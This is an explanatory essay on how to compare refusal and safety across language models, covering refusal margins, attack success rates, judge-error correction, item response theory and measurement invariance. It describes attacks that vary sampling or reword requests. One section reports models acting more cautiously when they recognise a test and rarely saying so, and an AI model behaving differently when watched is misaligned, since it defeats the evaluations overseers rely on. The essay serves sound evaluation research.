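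Giving two models the same anchor values doesn't mean they are equally safe. The Celsius scale works because water freezes at the same temperature whichever thermometer measures it, but the average margin on harmful prompts can differ between models. Setting that average to 0 for every model removes any real difference between the models' averages. Suppose model J has an average refusal margin of 6 on harmful prompts and −6 on harmless ones, and model K has averages of −2 and −6. At a relative position of 0, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favour of refusing for J and 7.4 to 1 in favour of complying for K. At 0.5, the odds are even for J and about 55 to 1 in favour of complying for K.

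Rescaling also can't remove differences that arise when one model's margin is a nonlinear function of the other's. Suppose the tendency to refuse has a strength of 10 on harmful prompts, 5 on successful attempts and 0 on harmless prompts in both models. If the first model's margin equals this strength, the relative position of successful attempts is (5 − 10) / (0 − 10), or 0.5. If the second model's margin is the square of the strength, their relative position is (25 − 100) / (0 − 100), or 0.75.

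The distortion can be large. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* recalculates every position using percentile ranks instead of raw scores. The new positions correlate well with the originals (0.86 and 0.92), but some distances between models change a lot. In the fictional scenarios, the distance between Llama and Qwen doubles from 0.57 to 1.14. The distance between Gemma in the fictional scenarios and Qwen in the multi-turn conversations falls from 0.63 to 0.27.

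A scale factor that varies from prompt to prompt doesn't cancel, because the proof only holds if a is the same in every term. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, rewording the instructions changed some models' scale factors. Using harmless prompts in the same format as the harmful ones controls for the format's wording, but not for differences between individual requests. Item response models, which estimate the difficulty of each exam question separately, are better suited to those differences.

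### The zero-one rule for people's preferences

Economists have tried the same repair on people. Alice's choices can show how much she prefers coffee to tea relative to her other preferences, but not whether this matters more to her than beer over vodka matters to Bob, because each person's utility has an arbitrary unit. The zero-one rule gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1:

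rescaled utility = (utility − worst) / (best − worst)

This is two-anchor rescaling, and it removes the same constants and scale factors. The standard objection is that some people may care more than others, and the rule would then erase a real difference. The economist Amartya Sen also doubted that the rule is uniquely fair. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes his alternative, which sets the worst option to 0 and the sum of a person's utilities to 1. That rule is just as symmetrical and can give different answers.

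In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued for the rule without relying on fairness. His argument, according to *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a forum summary he called accurate, is that two people at the bottom of their own rankings both have none of their preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. Hausman still thought the rule gave unfair results, and concluded that well-being must be something other than satisfied preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman hasn't shown that the rule is the only way to compare preferences.

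Hausman's argument would apply to refusal margins if alignment strength meant only where a prompt falls in a model's own range. Two models would then be equally strong at the top of their ranges by definition, even if they behaved very differently. People who rank models by alignment want to know about those differences in behavior, which this definition leaves out.

Anchoring on extremes could also let one prompt with an extreme margin set the unit for all of a model's other margins. *Statistical normalization methods* describes a similar problem for someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is right. One theory forbids all lying, and the other is a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. The zero-one rule makes a lie as bad under the first theory as those ten billion lives are under the second, so even a tiny credence in the first theory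 would rule out lying to a murderer to save one's family.

The paper tentatively prefers to give every theory the same variance, which is close to using z-scores for margins. It does so because theories with equal credence should have equal influence on a decision, and it leaves open whether equal variance reflects how the theories really compare. An evaluator who ranks models doesn't need to give them equal influence. The ranking is a claim about how the models really compare, so equal variance would have to be true of them as well as fair.

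### A score from internal activations

In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for a comparable score in a model's activations rather than in the text it writes. They give each model four kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, adversarial ones, plain harmful requests, and adversarial ones with the assistant's replies replaced by a fixed refusal. They record the activations just before each reply. They find the directions in which activations vary most during ordinary conversations, and measure the angle between a conversation's path and the direction that leads away from this ordinary region. Doubling all the activations doesn't change this angle, which is one reason to expect it to be more comparable across models than a logit.

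The next step measures how far two kinds of conversation differ in their angles, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. The final score combines two ratios:

score = ½ × (adversarial vs ordinary) / (plain harmful vs ordinary) + ½ × (lowest adversarial vs refusal) / (highest adversarial vs refusal)

The first ratio adds up the differences over the whole conversation, and the second uses the lowest and highest values at any stage. Each ratio depends on its own assumption about the unit. If a model barely reacts to plain harmful requests, the first ratio has a small denominator, which raises the model's score and makes it look safer.

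Lin and colleagues validated the score by comparing its ranking of models with a ranking from conventional adversarial tests, averaged over 21 test protocols and more than 7,000 cases. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They report that agreement is near-perfect within selected groups of models and declines mildly as the pool grows, but remains high and statistically significant.

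The paper's own results table, which lists both ratios and an overall safety score for each model, is less encouraging. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ratios of 0.08 and 0.24 average 0.16, the lowest combined score in the table, but its overall safety score of 80.0 is the third highest. Across 35 of the 36 models, the equally weighted average of the listed ratios has a τ of only about 0.1 with overall safety. The plotted scores may have been processed further, or the agreement may hold mainly within the selected groups. Either way, the table doesn't support using the score to rank models from different families.

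The ranking also depends on which conversations the evaluator uses. Between different sets of adversarial conversations, the average τ was 0.54, so about 23% of model pairs switched order. Changing the set of ordinary conversations gave a similar τ of 0.52. Even a τ of 1 would validate only the order of the models, not the size of the differences between them.

The evidence is better for changes within one model. Lin and colleagues trained copies of the same base model towards either safe or harmful answers. In about 76% of the runs towards harmful answers, the internal measure changed before the rates of refusal and unsafe replies did. The measure would therefore be useful as an early warning during training, when the developer compares a model only with its own earlier versions.

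## Which comparisons of refusal across models are valid?

An evaluator can compare models' behaviour directly by measuring how often each one refuses, or how often an attack succeeds against it. These rates have the same unit for every model, which rescaling can't achieve for margins. They can still mislead, because two rates with the same name may measure different things.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and both also apply to refusal rates. The estimands (the quantities the evaluator wants to know) must be comparable, and each rate must validly measure its estimand. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

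### One attempt against 392

Published comparisons of attacks make this kind of mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one in which two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat had success rates of 31% and 89%. The attack with the lower rate, GCG, adds optimised text to a harmful request. The other, generation exploitation, leaves the request alone and varies sampling settings such as temperature. But GCG got one reply per request, while generation exploitation got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings) and kept the most promising one. If a single reply is harmful 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

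1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

So the gap between 31% and 89% doesn't show which attack works better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests at each temperature setting. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature, because fewer requests had a success rate of practically zero.

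Two models can have the same average success rate for one attempt but very different rates over 49 attempts, so a comparison has to include the number of attempts and the decoding settings.

The prompts also have to match the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a set of 160 "harmful" prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A low refusal rate on prompts like these is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

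### Correcting for the judge's errors

Most evaluators use a language model or a classifier to judge replies. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly labels harmful. On average,

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. The observed rates are nevertheless 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. The figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B. Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

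α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The evaluator needs human labels for a sample of replies to estimate the TPR and FPR. The correction also needs a judge that does better than chance, because the denominator is zero for a judge at chance.

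Judges can differ greatly on the same replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared three language-model judges with human labels on 596 replies, and the judges identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy also varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the reply, and was often close to chance. Judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use, because people in that study labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most easy refusals.

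An evaluator who measures a judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another can rank the models wrongly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large to judge whether their answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points lower, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points lower (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3 points lower). The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points lower to 52.8 points higher.

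Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = rate in the human-labelled replies + λ × (judge's rate in the test replies − judge's rate in the labelled replies)

PPI++ uses the weight λ that minimizes variance, so λ shrinks towards zero if the judge is uninformative. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. PPI++ also needs a separate set of human labels for every model.

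### Item response theory

Even a perfectly judged refusal rate depends on how hard the prompts are. Exam designers have the same problem when candidates sit different papers, and many of them solve it with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. For refusals, the common two-parameter version is

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

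where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the value of θ at which the prompt gets a refusal half the time, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models on either side of b. With θ = 1 and a = 2, a model refuses a prompt with b = 0 88% of the time and a prompt with b = 2 only 12% of the time.

The log-odds of refusal, a × (θ − b), resemble a refusal margin. Unlike margins, they have a common unit across models, because each prompt's a and b are assumed to be the same for every model. The comparison is valid only if that assumption holds.

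In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to the replies of 192 models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. They collected one reply per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0 and estimated a separate θ for each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain a set of correlations.

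One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The three factors were refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01). The third factor is less certain because some checks supported only two, but all the checks ruled out a single safety score.

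Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, they found one dominant factor, 7.4 times as large as the next by the usual measure. They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, for 1.9 million replies. But a fitted safety trait depends on the prompts used to fit it, and theirs were nearly all harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get the highest possible score on them. The eight benchmarks also tested over-refusal and truthfulness.

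### Prompts that work differently for different models

A prompt shows differential item functioning if two groups of models with the same general tendency to refuse (θ) respond to it differently. For example, if a developer trained its models on the exact AdvBench prompts, those models would refuse AdvBench prompts more often than their θ predicts, and a ranking based on AdvBench would favour them.

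Zhang and colleagues looked for this between languages by adding three terms to the formula:

P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × [(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

Here δ is the change in a model's tendency in that language, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. To separate γ from τ, the paper uses 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work most similarly across languages and holds τ close to zero for them.

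Some of the largest values of τ came from translation errors. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" was translated as "warm a car", so models were answering a different question. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safety is worst in languages with little training data. However, 16 of those 22 were versions of Grok, and the 61 configurations came from only 16 models at different sampling settings.

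Choosing anchors is somewhat circular, because an evaluator needs a common scale to find prompts that work the same way in both groups, and needs such prompts to build the scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) raises a related problem: standard tests compare groups of equal ability, but equal ability has no clear meaning if the language itself changes how well models perform. Anchors also cannot reveal a bias that affects every prompt equally. If a judge's errors made one family look more inclined to refuse by the same amount on every prompt, the bias would appear only as a higher fitted θ for that family.

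Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, applied the idea to model families, using five benchmarks of ability instead of safety. They rescored models on the half of each benchmark that differed least between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other switched order, compared with 11% to 25% for random halves. If refusal benchmarks behave similarly, the choice of questions is unlikely to reverse a large difference between two families but could reverse a difference of a point or less.

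### Testing measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the general condition behind these tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition from 1993 by the psychometrician William Meredith. A score is invariant if, among test-takers with the same level of the hidden trait, its distribution is the same in every group. In a simple linear version,

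score on indicator i = intercept + loading × trait + noise

If the loadings are equal in two groups, a one-unit difference in the trait has the same effect on the score in both. If the intercepts are also equal, the evaluator can compare the groups' average levels. An unequal loading would give the refusal margin a different unit in each group, as the scale factor κ does, and an unequal intercept would give it a different zero.

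To test invariance, an evaluator could collect several indicators, such as refusal rates on four kinds of prompt and a median margin, from many models in each of two families. The evaluator would then use confirmatory factor analysis to fit the equation twice, once with separate loadings and intercepts for each family and once with shared ones. A significantly worse fit with shared values would be evidence against invariance. No test of this kind seems to have been published for refusal margins.

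Two individual models aren't enough, because estimating a loading requires variation in the trait within each group. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of each model would supply some variation, but they would be so closely related that the effective sample size would be much smaller than the number of versions. Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has settled what the population of language models is, or what a representative sample would be. They also argue that we can't assume invariance between models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data.

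### Models that recognise a test

Even a valid measurement of a model's behaviour during a test can poorly predict its behaviour in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in six languages, each with one of five introductory notes. Telling the models that they were in a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 percentage points and of harmless prompts by 3.9. Telling them only that the company logged replies to improve its product raised refusals by 2.5 and 0.4 points, respectively.

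Garg and colleagues told the models about the test, so the result doesn't show how much models change when they recognize a test on their own. Earlier work they cite found a gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. But a shift of 14 points in one model and none in another would reverse many rankings.

A model's reasoning may not reveal that it has recognised a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, could identify evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, because a model may do any one of these without the next.

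Item response theory can partly detect when a model is more cautious during a test than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout a test or only on some prompts. Selective caution produced an improbable pattern of refusals, which their method flagged in at least 80% of runs. Models that were cautious throughout looked like ordinary strict models, and the method flagged only 35% of those runs. Adding a comparison with the same model's earlier θ raised detection to 94–97% for every type of caution. A model that had learned to hide the change might be harder to detect.

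### What each claim needs

Each of the three claims that "more strongly aligned" can stand for needs its own experiment:

| | How often it refuses | How well it separates requests | How hard its refusals are to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The full reply is a refusal | The full reply is a refusal, counted separately for harmful and harmless requests | At least one reply gives harmful help within the attempt budget |
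| Prompts | The same sample for both models, from the population in the claim | Harmful and harmless requests on similar topics, labelled under one stated policy | Harmful requests that both models refuse as written, with the same attack methods |
| Decoding settings | The same for both models, or each model's normal settings | As for refusal rate | As for refusal rate, with any settings the attacker can change |
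| Judge | Error rates measured on each model's replies | Error rates for each model and each kind of request | Error rates for each model and attack, with human checks of apparent successes |
| Attempt budget | One reply per prompt, or an average over several | As for refusal rate | The same stated number for both models, ideally at several budgets |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the difference in rates, including judge error | Interval for the difference in d′ or J | Interval for the difference in the share overturned, resampling whole requests |

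*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically without uncertainty intervals.

They also propose weighting each category of request by how common it is among real users. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate. After weighting, these rates correspond to about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 queries and one unrefused hate request in 15,000. Such weights are appropriate for claims about what users will encounter, but not for claims about a fixed list of dangerous requests.

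### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares two invented models, Alder and Birch, on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. Both run at a temperature of 1 and reply once to each request. On the harmful requests, the median refusal margin is 11 for Alder and 4 for Birch, so Alder ranks well ahead by margin.

A judge then reads the full replies to the harmful requests and labels 81% of Alder's and 81.5% of Birch's as refusals. To measure the judge's errors, people label 200 refusals and 200 other replies from each model. The judge recognises 95% of Alder's refusals, but it also counts 25% of Alder's other replies as refusals, because they open with an apology before helping. For Birch, these figures are 90% and 5%. The corrected refusal rates are

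Alder: (0.81 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.80

Birch: (0.815 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.90

Suppose Alder refuses 20% of the harmless requests and Birch refuses 8%, and the judge makes no errors on those requests. Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, is then 0.60 for Alder and 0.82 for Birch.

To test how hard the refusals are to overturn, the evaluator takes 300 harmful requests that both models refused and has another model write 100 rewordings of each. Both models reply once to every rewording, and people check each reply the judge labels harmful.

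| | Alder | Birch | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median margin on harmful requests | 11 | 4 | |
| Corrected refusal rate, harmful requests | 80% | 90% | 1 to 19 points higher for Birch |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.12 to 0.32 higher for Birch |
| Overturned by 1 rewording | 5% | 6% | From 3 points lower to 5 points higher for Birch |
| Overturned by at least 1 of 100 rewordings | 66% | 33% | 25 to 41 points lower for Birch |

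The intervals for refusal rate and J include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. All the intervals assume that the two models' results are independent, which usually makes them wider than necessary when both models answer the same requests.

Alder's margin is more sensitive to wording, so its larger size doesn't protect Alder. The evaluator can conclude that Birch refuses more of these harmful requests, separates the two kinds of request better, and has refusals that are harder to overturn with 100 rewordings. The results don't show which model's refusals are harder to overturn with a single rewording or a different kind of attack.

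### Where logits still help

Margins are still useful for tracking one model through training, and token probabilities can help estimate events too rare to count in samples, but neither can replace the judge. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested Temporal Logit Observability and found that the average logit score favoured compliance in 92.3% of successful attacks, but also in 49.7% of failed ones.

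Logits could also make a comparison between models more precise without being comparable themselves. The PPI++ formula accepts any score that helps predict the human labels, so an evaluator could use the first-token refusal probability in place of the judge's verdict. Suppose people label 400 of a model's replies, chosen at random, and find that 80% are refusals. The average first-token refusal probability is 0.86 on those 400 prompts and 0.84 on 10,000 others from the same source. With λ = 0.8, the estimated refusal rate is

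0.80 + 0.8 × (0.84 − 0.86) = 0.784

The evaluator would do this separately for each model and compare the resulting refusal rates. If a model's token list omitted its usual refusals, the first-token probability would predict the labels poorly and λ would be close to zero. The estimate would then rely almost entirely on the human labels, so a poor token list would make the comparison less precise but wouldn't systematically favour either model.
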